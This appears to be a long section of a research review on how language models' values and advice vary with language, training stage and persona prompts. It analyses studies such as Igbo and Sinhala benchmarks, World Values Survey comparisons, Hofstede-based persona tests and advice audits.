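Different values and poor understanding of a language can produce similar test results. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three models the Defining Issues Test, which asks which considerations matter most in a dilemma. The score rises when respondents favour general principles over rules or social approval. All three models scored much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese. They may have given more weight to social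 rules in those two languages, or only half understood the sentences they were ranking.

Recent tests in South Asian languages raise the same problem. Muthugala and colleagues found that some of the largest drops in accuracy from English to Sinhala were on statements about politeness, respect, shamefulness and spirituality. The meaning of such statements depends heavily on wording, so the models may have missed what the Sinhala versions implied. Scores varied widely between models in Ridoy and colleagues' Bengali tests, which suggests that results also depend a lot on the model.

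Tests of values in African languages are harder to find. The 2025 study that included Swahili used questions machine-translated from English, and Jeripity Venkata's Nigerian prompts were in English. The most detailed recent work on an African language is *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, from October 2026, which tests cultural knowledge rather than values. A model that can explain an Igbo proverb about providing for the extended family first could still advise the student to put herself first.

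The study has 296 questions about kinship, funerals, proverbs and other customs, drawn from Igbo sources and checked by native speakers. Each question appears in English and Igbo, both as multiple choice and as an open question. On multiple choice, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% when the whole prompt was in Igbo, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell by only 1.1 points.

The open answers show that most models didn't have the knowledge in English either. An Igbo linguist rated the answers' cultural accuracy from 0 to 2, and no model except Gemini averaged much above 0.1 across the prompt types. Asking in Igbo made no statistically significant difference to this score for six of the eight models. GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87% of the questions in this sample but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini's accuracy rose from 0.24 in English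 to 0.78 in Igbo, so a local language can sometimes bring out knowledge that English doesn't. However, one person did all the rating, and these models are now old.

The linguist also labelled the errors, using "Western default" for answers that replaced an Igbo practice with a Western one. These were less common in Igbo than in English, but only because some models could not write coherently in Igbo, so the drop does not show that the models followed Igbo practices more closely. Answers labelled as breakdowns rose from 17 in English to 158 in Igbo, and those labelled as repetition rose from 0 to 124.

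Even when a model fails most of a test, the cause can be the test's setup rather than its language. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B returned nothing for 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions because it had used up its output limit on reasoning. The researchers counted these as wrong, but when the model answered questions with the options in their original order, 97% of its answers were correct.

### Telling skew from incompetence

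Cultural skew and loss of competence need different remedies. A model that can't follow a question in Igbo may need more Igbo training text, but that text won't necessarily help if the model can follow the question and still tends to give individualist advice.

Suppose a model gets 100 dilemmas, each with an individualist and a collectivist option. It picks the individualist option 80 times in English and 55 times in Igbo. Its values may have moved towards those of Igbo speakers. But it would get the same result if it understood only a sixth of the Igbo dilemmas and guessed on the rest:

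$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 80\% + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 50\% = 55\%$$

Asking every question again in different words can help distinguish a model with stable values from one that is guessing. A model with stable values should give nearly all the same answers. A model that understands a sixth of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest would repeat only about 58% of its answers. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) proposes measures of consistency across reworded questions, related questions, different formats and translations. A difference between a model's answers in English and Igbo means little unless its answers are consistent within each language. Researchers should also reverse the order of the options, because a confused model that always picks the first one would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

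A model can misread a sentence the same way every time, so consistent answers don't show that it understood the question. A study should therefore include questions in the same language whose answers hardly anyone disputes. The easy items in Ridoy and colleagues' Bengali set, such as the parent who reminds a son to look both ways, would work well for this, though they are of little use for measuring whose values a model prefers. If the model fails them, its answers to harder dilemmas aren't evidence of its values. The study should also count refusals, empty answers and replies in the wrong language separately, because scoring them as disagreement treats a technical failure as a cultural difference.

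In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), Aksoy found that models' moral scores in English differed from those in other languages, and concluded that the models were adapting to each language instead of imposing English norms. But random errors would also make the answers differ from the English ones. The differences show adaptation only if the answers move towards those of the people who speak the language.

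Free-text advice needs one more check because a generic answer can hide a model's failure to understand the question. "Talk openly with your parents and think about what you want" sounds sensible in any language, and a judge would probably score it as individualist. A researcher could change a fact that should affect the advice, for example by adding that the student's parents sold their land to pay her fees, or that she has a scholarship and doesn't need their money. If the advice changes in English but stays the same in Igbo, the model probably failed to process the details in Igbo. If the advice responds to the facts in both languages but still puts the student's own wishes first, cultural skew is the better explanation.

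## Which stage of training sets the default, and what retraining changes

Suppose a model interprets every detail of the medical student's Igbo message correctly and still gives advice that puts her own wishes first. To change that, a developer would need to know where the preference came from. It could come from the pretraining text, the human ratings, the written principles, or the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a base model to act as an assistant.

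To separate these causes, a researcher would train copies of one model that differ in only one part of their training. One copy might learn from raters in Lagos and another from raters in California. Hardly anyone can afford this with a leading model, so researchers use small open models or compare saved versions of one model from different stages of its training. Comparing saved versions shows when a lean appeared, but not which examples or ratings produced it.

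Base models are also hard to test, because they may continue the student's letter instead of answering it. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Rozado, who found that chat models leaned left on political questionnaires while their base models were comparatively neutral. Post-training may have added the lean, but the base models could also have looked neutral because they answered at random.

### What the training data contains

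English made up more than 93% of GPT-3's training data, as Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) note in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. Pretraining on that text could explain a Western default, although speakers of the same language can hold different values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared three model families' answers with World Values Survey responses in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It found no consistent link between how well a model handled a language and how closely its answers matched people's. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on Japanese moral norms written in English outperformed one fine-tuned on Western norms written in Japanese.

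A developer can also filter the training data. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), DeepSeek removed material reflecting specifically American views for DeepSeek-V2, which then scored lower on tests of alignment with the United States. A lower score doesn't mean that the model moved closer to any other population. The survey answers of the later DeepSeek-R1 still resembled Americans' more than any other population's.

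In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag millions of items from public training datasets, to see what cultural content a model is given at each stage of training. They counted an item as cultural if it involved, for example, local customs, preferences, stereotypes, food or holidays.

| Dataset | Stage | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
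| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |

By Sahu and colleagues' own figures, the preference data has more cultural content than the example answers, although they describe a decline at every stage. The later datasets contain far more mathematics and code, but this explains only part of the drop from the pretraining data. If Dolci had covered subjects in the same proportions as CulturaX, its share of cultural content would still have been only about 26%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the tagging. The tagger read whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later stages, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line request.

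A stage with only a small share of cultural content may also have a considerable effect on values. The student's message names no country or custom, so a tagger might well label it "no culture". But a model could learn an individualist default from thousands of such requests if every example answer was advice to follow one's own interests.

### Before and after post-training

Between June and October 2021, Johnson and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-3 that had undergone little post-training. They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. GPT-3 recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. It distorted UN and UNESCO documents less.

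These cases suggest that a model can tend to frame issues in American ways before developers have modified it much. But the study is qualitative, and some of the distortions could simply reflect the model's lack of ability. For example, GPT-3 turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminism into dating advice based on gender stereotypes, which isn't distinctively American. The model was also changing, since the researchers noticed that its responses had improved markedly by July.

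Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found that models' tendency to favour particular countries grew after pretraining. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and told models to choose which place to answer about. In the largest test, eight chat models answered in 24 languages. They most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five models mentioned Japan most, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini mentioned Japan and the United States equally often.

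A separate test, in English only, compared base models with their post-trained versions. OLMo's developers publish versions from each stage, so the researchers could also see what the example answers did on their own. They measured how evenly each model spread its mentions across countries, where a higher score means a more even spread:

| Model | Base | After example answers | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
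| OLMo-2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The largest change came during training on the example answers, when mentions of Japan and the United States rose sharply. The final OLMo models still named more countries than the base models did (158 instead of 102 for OLMo-2 7B), but they repeated a few of them much more often. Post-training tends to make a model's output less varied, so this could happen even if the examples had no cultural slant. The test measures which countries a model mentions, not its values, so a model that always picks Japan when describing family life could still tell the student to study design.

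Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer to testing values. They trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 on example answers from either WildChat, a public set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a public set of synthetic tasks. During training they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

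A small Llama model ended up with different stances on immigration depending on which example answers it was trained on. Training on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability had nearly peaked after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. This is the strongest evidence here that example answers can set a default, because both versions started from the same base model.

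GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides, and the models that learned from its conversations became more neutral too. This is consistent with Haslett and colleagues' suspicion that Chinese and American models give similar answers partly because new models learn from the output of American ones.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training, in which a model learns to produce the better-rated of two answers. They conclude that it rarely changes the stances set by the example answers, because the two answers in standard datasets usually express much the same values. Their figures are less clear-cut, since one of the three methods they tried raised support by 0.27 on climate change and by 0.18 on immigration, and the immigration increase was larger than Alpaca's in the small Llama model. When they built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers differed in values, preference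 training could change the model's stances.

Raters could therefore shift a default if they consistently preferred answers with particular values. But UltraFeedback, the standard dataset behind those figures, uses ratings from an AI model, so the experiment is weak evidence about human raters. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that human raters influenced Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which rates the importance of God at 7 or 8 out of 10 even when answering as Chinese people, although 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1. The raters may have found low answers disrespectful. This is a guess, because Czolgowski and Iyasele didn't test a version of Qwen from before the rating stage.

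### Does Claude's constitution explain its values?

Pourdavood's title, *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, suggests another possible cause. The constitution Anthropic uses in training may explain why Claude's survey answers most resemble those of Germans and the Dutch. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the first substantive version, from 2023, as a list of short rules for choosing between responses. That version's sources included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. The current version, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, relies more on broad values such as wisdom and gives reasons for all its guidance.

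A document like this could plausibly produce a Western default. Johnson and colleagues note that critics have accused even the Universal Declaration of favouring Western liberal values. If training rewards answers that respect individual rights, the model may come to treat the student's career as her decision alone.

There seems to be no published comparison, however, between Claude and a version trained without the constitution. The similar survey answers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 can't substitute for one, because the two models probably share much of their training data as well as their principles. Also, Sonnet 4 came out in 2025 and Anthropic published the current constitution in 2026, so a passage in the current text may not have influenced the answers Pourdavood collected.

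Models from OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies also lean towards self-expression, even though Anthropic's constitution didn't shape them. So the constitution can't be necessary for the general lean, but it could still explain how Claude differs from other models.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents, whom they had sorted into five types using Schwartz's ten values. Even two Claude models were nearest to different types, Sonnet 4.6 to the "Dynamic Challenger" and Opus 4.6 to "Conventional Authority". These labels exaggerate the difference, since the same three values (stimulation, achievement and conformity) top the list for both models. The researchers attribute the narrow range of values they found across models to current alignment practices, but comparing finished models with people can't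 show which stage of training narrowed the range.

Anthropic could test the constitution's effect by training two copies of a model on the same data but giving one a constitution that ranks family obligations above personal choice. The nearest published experiment may be one by Huang and colleagues, which Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise. There, training with principles gathered from the public reduced social bias on nine dimensions and left general ability almost unchanged. Written principles can evidently change a model's behaviour, but a test of bias doesn't show whether they change its advice about parents.

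### Retraining on survey answers

Developers can try to change a default without knowing its cause by training the model further on answers from people they want it to resemble. To show that the model has learned more than those answers, they have to test it on something else. Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested their trained models on new respondents but the same survey topics, and found that training had made the models' answers more uniform. To see whether mainstream Western answers were responsible, they left Americans and Australians out of one version of the training, but uniformity still increased. When asked about religious attendance, the Qwen3 model trained without those groups mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people had chosen.

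In a harder test, Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five personas for each of two models whose answers matched real people's answers worst. These were all American for the Polish model Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B. They trained the models on those groups' most common answers to 200 or more WVS questions, leaving out everything about religion, and then asked the models, "How important is God in your life?" Training took less than 15 minutes per model because the method, LoRA, adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

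The table gives the average change in the distance between the models' answers and people's, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Personas | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik also improved on a question it hadn't trained on, which Czolgowski and Iyasele take as a sign that it had learned how these groups of Americans tend to answer. A simpler explanation is that it had learned to give higher numbers. Playing one group of American men aged 30 to 49, it had originally answered 5 about nine times in ten, although 37% of the real men answered 10. Higher numbers would bring its answers closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks and further from those of secular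 Chinese people, which is mostly what happened. If it had learned something about Americans in particular, the other American personas should have improved too.

Qwen3-4B got worse on four of its five target personas, although with only five personas the change wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across the 58 personas left out of training, gains for some countries offset losses for others, so neither model's average changed significantly. The five personas Bielik did worst on were all Americans before training and all older Chinese people afterward.

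In the test, the models still had to answer as a persona and give a number, as in training, so the experiment can't show whether either model's default changed or whether it would give different advice.

### Training on Sri Lankan values

Muthugala and colleagues used different formats for training and testing. They had GPT-5 Mini turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with one of the 40 values from their survey and an explanation of how the scenario supported it. They translated the scenarios into Sinhala with Google Translate, then trained three base models on 120,000 of them plus 50,000 general examples in Sinhala. The models learned to write explanations, but on the benchmark they had to judge which of two statements was justifiable.

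| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unusable answers before | Unusable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights trained | 0.610 | 0.863 | 18.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 0.610 | 0.790 | 18.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 0.645 | 0.736 | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 0.734 | 0.569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Much of the improvement came from the models giving usable answers more often. If the benchmark counts unusable answers as wrong, as seems likely, the 9B Qwen model was right on about 75% of its usable answers both before and after training, but the fully trained 4B model improved from about 75% to 86%. That gain may not come from the Sri Lankan values, because Muthugala and colleagues report no version trained only on the general Sinhala examples. Practice in following instructions and reading Sinhala could account for some of it.

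After retraining, Aya Expanse was less accurate at judging what is justifiable, especially in Sinhala, where its accuracy fell from 0.655 to 0.408. But it had learned to explain how a situation supports a Sri Lankan value, and its English explanations were the best of any model on scenarios held back from training.

The benchmark may not require much specifically Sri Lankan knowledge. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.953 without this training, and telling models to judge by Sri Lankan or by universal standards made less difference than changing the language. Every explanation in the training data supports its value, so a model gets little practice with conflicts between values, which matter for personal advice. It could learn that Sri Lankans care about both tradition and personal growth and still not know which should come first for the student.

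### Training for the same answer in every language

A different kind of retraining is meant to keep a model's answers the same whatever language the question is in. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, give the example of a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They asked three models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, all about everyday life. They then used preference training to teach each model to give the answer it had given in the most languages in all eight.

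The researchers measured agreement between languages with a version of kappa that treats every unusable answer as a disagreement. On new questions, agreement rose from 0.309 to 0.405 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.409 to 0.484 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.581 to 0.658 for Gemma 2 27B. It also improved in 29 of 30 comparisons when the models replied freely without answer options, a format they hadn't trained on.

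Retraining made Llama more consistent, but it also lowered the share of its answers that matched a country when the prompt gave it that nationality, from 49.9% to 43.1%. Its accuracy on questions about local customs fell by 7.8 points for the eight countries in the training data and by 5.5 points for other countries. A softer rule for choosing the preferred answer recovered most of these losses. The other two models changed much less.

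Training a model on its own majority answer could also spread its existing lean to every language. The answers preferred in training favoured the United States by up to 4.1 percentage points more than the models' original answers did, but after training, no country's share of the answers had moved by more than 1.2 points.

All of this concerns everyday knowledge, so nobody knows whether the method would affect values in the same way. If it did, the student would get the same advice in Mandarin as in English, but that advice could still be individualist. Resck and colleagues recommend the method only when the user's identity is explicit, because otherwise adapting to the language is often appropriate.

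## What changes when a model is asked to answer as someone from another culture

Retraining requires access to a model's weights, but anyone can write a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. The medical student could put one in front of her own question. Researchers have tried several forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Country alone | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" |
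| Country with age or sex | "a young female from Saudi Arabia" |
| Full profile | A short biography with stated views on religion, trust, national pride and so on |
| Native speaker | "You are a native Korean speaker" |
| Occupation | "You are an average human being working as an accountant" |

When the prompt names only a country, the model has to fill in the values from what it has learned about that country, whereas a full profile supplies them. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B wrote a persona for each of 93,312 combinations of ten characteristics, such as religiosity and trust in other people. These cover much the same topics as the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. If a model playing a distrustful persona gives a distrustful answer, it has followed a description, which is not evidence that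 it knows how Egyptians, for example, feel about strangers.

Two other requests are easy to confuse with a persona prompt. Users can state their own country, as in the advice audits, or they can ask the model to predict how someone from a country would answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 101 WVS questions for 13 countries, writing each prompt in a language the survey's interviewers had used there.

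### How much of the gap a persona closes

To score a prompt, Wedgwood and colleagues needed three things for every question: the model's answer in English with no country mentioned ($B$), its answer to the new prompt ($R$), and the spread of answers that people in the country gave ($H$). The prompt's alignment score is the amount by which it brought the model closer to those people:

$$\text{alignment} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

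For questions with ordered options, $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the others it is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Dividing the alignment score by the original gap, $d(B,H)$, gives the percentage of the gap that the prompt closed:

| Model | Local language only | User names the country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
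| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

A negative figure means the answers moved away from local ones. The figures exclude questions without a usable answer. For Gemini, these were 14% of the questions with a persona and 21% of the questions that asked for a prediction.

Personas therefore closed between 6% and 16% of the gap. Cultural prompting had shortened the average distance on the map by much more, 35 to 39%, for the three newest models that Tao and colleagues tested. The difference is smaller than it looks because Tao and colleagues compared averages, while Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a whole population's answers, which no single answer can fully match when people disagree.

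Suppose 40% of a country's people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that chooses the fourth option is 0.67 away from them on average. The second option is the closest to their answers but is still 0.27 away, so even a perfect persona would reduce the distance by only 60%. The largest possible reduction in the study is unknown, but it must be well below 100%.

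Persona prompts shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.193 on average but brought them only 0.031 closer to local ones. For Claude, the figures were 0.192 and 0.019. Limited room for improvement doesn't explain why so much of the shift didn't bring the answers closer. Some of that shift came from the change of language, since asking in the local language with no persona already shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137. Some was probably chance, because each model answered each version of a question only once.

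The models also seem to contain more information about local opinion than they use when answering as a persona. Their predictions were closer to people's answers than their persona responses were in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Both methods may have been less accurate because every prompt ended by telling the model, if it was unsure, to pick the option that "best matches your view", even though the task was to give someone else's.

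Predictions improved most on religion and for countries whose values are far from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They improved little for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions got worse for all three. GPT-4o's answers had also gotten worse with a Finnish persona.

Questions about institutions were harder. When predicting answers, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic than average about science, when they are less so. A model can evidently learn from ordinary text that Jordanians are religious, but how much Indians trust their courts is less widely known.

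Models built for a particular language did no better overall. With a persona, Russia's YandexGPT-5-Lite scored 0.020 on Russian answers, slightly above GPT-5.4's 0.012, but its predictions were worse than those of all four large models. The Arabic model Jais gained almost nothing from personas (0.004) across Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Both YandexGPT-5-Lite and Jais have only eight billion parameters, so size may matter more than where a model comes from.

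### Naming the culture or using its language

Wedgwood and colleagues wrote their persona prompts in the local language, which may have made the personas' effect look weaker than it is. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested the effects of language and persona separately. They tested ten models, most of them from 2024, on 39 WVS items and the 24 questions of Hofstede's survey for 11 countries. First-language speakers checked the translations.

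The baseline prompt told the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". Without this instruction, some models switched between answering as a person and answering as software. GPT-4 rated leisure either as very important or, because an AI has no use for it, as not at all important.

For each question or dimension, a correlation measures how closely the models' answers varied from country to country in the same way as people's. A correlation of 1 would mean the models reproduced the pattern exactly.

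| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, national persona | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, national persona | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the culture in the prompt helped more than writing the prompt in its language, and personas worked better in English than in the local language. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming the culture did, but mostly in ways unrelated to how people in those countries differ. Naming a culture also reduced refusals. The models gave usable answers to 97% of the English persona prompts, compared with 90% of prompts that specified no perspective.

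These correlations show whether a model puts Egypt and Germany in the right order on a question, but it could do that and still be far from both. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore also compared each persona's answers across 23 WVS questions with the average answers in every country. The results for five of the English personas are less encouraging:

| Persona | Correlation with people from that country | Correlation with Germans |
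|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iranian | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Brazilian | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Indian | 0.20 | 0.67 |

When models were asked to answer as Indians, their answers resembled German opinion much more than Indian opinion. Their answers as Egyptians matched Indian opinion better than their answers as Indians did (a correlation of 0.57 against 0.20). Of the five personas, only the Egyptian one gave answers closer to its own country's opinion than to Germany's. That comparison overstates the resemblance, because interviewers in Egypt didn't ask about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or sex before marriage, which are probably among the questions where the models would have matched Egyptian opinion least.

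Still, the Egyptian persona had an effect. Without it, when the models answered in Arabic as "a human", their answers correlated at 0.26 with Egyptians' and 0.69 with Germans'.

### Overshooting and stereotypes

A persona can exaggerate some differences between countries and understate others. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measured how much answers varied between countries by dividing the standard deviation of the country averages by their mean. For the WVS questions overall, the result was similar for people (0.21) and English personas (0.18), but the gap was larger on some questions. On how justifiable homosexuality is, people in the 11 countries differed twice as much as the personas did (0.59 against 0.29). On the importance of politics, the personas differed more than twice as much as people did (0.24 against 0.10) and tended to get the order of the countries wrong.

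Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, looked closely at one pair of countries. They tested JEV, a model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer option and never writes text. It answered Hofstede's survey as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched by age and sex. The table compares the differences between the two sets of personas, with the survey in English, with the differences in Hofstede's published scores:

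| Dimension | Published difference (Saudi minus American) | JEV's personas |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 |

The gap between the personas was close to the real one in individualism, almost three times as large in indulgence, and reversed in long-term orientation. The reversal arose partly because the Saudi personas reported more national pride and gave more importance to doing favours for friends, both of which Hofstede's formula counts as short-term.

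To summarise all six dimensions, Asseri and Asseri treated each column as a vector, with $h$ for the published differences and $p$ for JEV's. They calculated how far JEV had moved in the right direction ($s$) and how far it remained from the published differences ($D$):

$$s = \frac{p \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2} \qquad D = \frac{\lVert p - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

In English, $s$ was 87% and $D$ was 62%. Both can be true. A walker who sets out for a town 100 km to the east and ends up 87 km east and 61 km north has covered 87% of the eastward distance but is still 62 km from the town. Reporting only $s$ would make the persona seem nearly perfect.

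With the survey in Arabic, $s$ fell to 62%, while $D$ was about the same, at 60%. Translating only the persona description made little difference, so the drop came mainly from translating the survey questions. This is consistent with the better results for English personas in the larger study, though the finding here is based on one translation of 24 questions.

The published scores are also a rough standard, because they come from different kinds of respondents in different periods. A second set of Saudi scores, from Almutairi and colleagues, has a much larger gap in indulgence (−54), so JEV would undershoot it rather than overshoot. But the second set has almost no gap in long-term orientation (+1), so JEV's answers on that dimension look wrong by either set of scores.

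Adding details to a persona weakened the effect of nationality. In English, $s$ was 96% for personas with only a country but 85% for those that also had an age and a sex. In Arabic, it fell from 81% to 57%. Elderly Saudi personas scored 58 points lower on individualism than young ones, a difference nearly as large as the gap between Saudis and Americans. Asseri and Asseri call such differences stereotyped. They may be, but older Saudis may really be less individualist, and the study has no human data by age to check this.

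Other stereotypes are easier to recognise. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked about an ideal job, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama 3.1 70B, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Purely numerical answers could reflect the same stereotypes without anyone noticing.

### One persona is not a population

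A persona prompt that names only a country also tends to produce the same answer each time. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, each model answered each question 12 times per prompt, and when the persona prompts were in English, an average of 87.5% of the replies gave the most common answer. A student who asked such a model what people in her country would advise could easily conclude that they all agree.

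Full profiles restore some variety. Greco and colleagues' personas covered a much wider area of the Inglehart–Welzel map than countries' averages do, which is expected because individuals vary more than averages. But each combination of characteristics appears exactly once, so outlooks that hardly anyone holds are as common among the personas as ordinary ones. To simulate a country this way, a researcher would first need to know how often each combination occurs there.

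The model also had to choose a plausible country for each persona, and it returned to its default in the parts of the profile that the researchers had left open. It chose mostly countries in North America and Europe, most often the United States, and gave about a fifth of the personas jobs in education or academia.

Occupations are a useful test of the same tendency because a job doesn't indicate which country a person is from. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure with 234 occupations and five open models, including Llama 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Most answers stayed on the self-expression side of the map, near Protestant Europe.

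The values expressed still varied by job. Auditors, insurance underwriters and cybersecurity analysts came out as more secular and closest to the Confucian countries. Police officers, judges and construction managers moved towards the centre of the map, and pastors moved towards its traditional end. No job came close to the average for African and Islamic countries.

As with single countries, the nearest group isn't necessarily a close match. The study also can't show whether the differences between jobs are realistic, because Eren and colleagues didn't compare the answers with those of real auditors or pastors.

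The counsellor and therapist personas were among the farthest towards self-expression. This result matters most for personal advice, because a company setting up an advice service might well tell its model to answer as a counsellor or therapist. Such a role may make the advice sound more expert, but it is unlikely to reduce the individualist lean.

### Advice from a "native speaker"

These studies all used survey questions. Won and Hu, at MIT, instead used their 600 forum questions to test whether a persona changes the advice models give. One question is "How to ask my father-in-law to stop entering our house unannounced?" They tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Qwen3.6.

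Developers and researchers often give a model a persona as an easy substitute for working in another language, so Won and Hu wanted to know whether the two methods produce the same advice. The models answered in English and then in two ways for each of 12 other languages, including Korean, Arabic, Swedish and Portuguese. In native-language generation, the model received a translated question, answered in that language and then translated its answer into English for comparison. With a persona, the model was told "You are a native Korean speaker", or the equivalent, and answered the original English question in English.

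In a separate task, the models chose between confrontation (with the other person or someone in authority), redirection (such as bringing in a mediator or compromising), and disengagement (pausing or reducing contact).

| Condition | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Native-language generation | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| Native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
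| Translated question, answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |

Native-language generation lowered the rate of confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, and the persona lowered it by 1.8. The persona therefore reproduced about a third of the shift:

$$\frac{34.1 - 32.3}{34.1 - 28.8} = \frac{1.8}{5.3} \approx 34\%$$

The instruction to answer as a Korean reproduced a quarter of the full shift in redirection (1.4 of 5.6 points). The last row of the table suggests that most of the rest came from reading the question in Korean, which evidently had a larger effect than the instruction. When the question was in Korean but the model had to answer in English, confrontation fell by 4.0 points, about 75% of the full shift, and redirection rose by 2.6 points, or 46%.

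Poor translation is unlikely to explain the pattern. When Won and Hu translated the questions back into English and asked those versions, confrontation rose slightly, to 35.4%. The pattern also held when they kept only the most faithful translations.

The averages hide large differences between languages. All the figures below compare with the same English rate of 34.1%:

| Languages | Confrontation, native-language generation | Confrontation, persona | Share of the shift reproduced |
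|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 23.0% | 28.0% | 55% |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 27.5% | 31.5% | 39% |
| Italian, Portuguese, Spanish | 30.7% | 33.4% | 21% |
| Dutch, German, Swedish | 34.1% | 37.0% | No shift to reproduce |

The personas put the four groups in the right order, with the East Asian languages the least confrontational. But the Dutch, German and Swedish personas added confrontation that was absent when the models worked in those languages. The models may have been reproducing the German and Dutch reputation for bluntness, though Won and Hu didn't test this.

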